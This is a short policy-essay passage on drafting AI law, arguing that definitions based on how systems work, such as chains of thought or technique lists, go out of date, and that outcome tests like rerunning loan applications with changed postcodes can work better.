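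Rules about how a system works also go out of date. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques, which legislators replaced with the broader wording about inference. If a law regulated "reasoning models" and defined them by their written chains of thought, a developer could avoid it by switching to continuous-thought models, which pass vectors forward instead of words. Numerical thresholds go out of date too. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. But the Commission can change that number without new legislation, and the meaning of the new number will be clear.

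A legislator can sometimes avoid these difficulties by requiring an experiment. For example, a law could require lenders to rerun a sample of applications with the postcodes changed, and limit how many decisions may differ, instead of banning credit models that reason from postcodes. This test targets a cause of unfair refusals and needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It would miss a model that inferred the neighbourhood from the applicant's school or employer, unless the lender changed those too.
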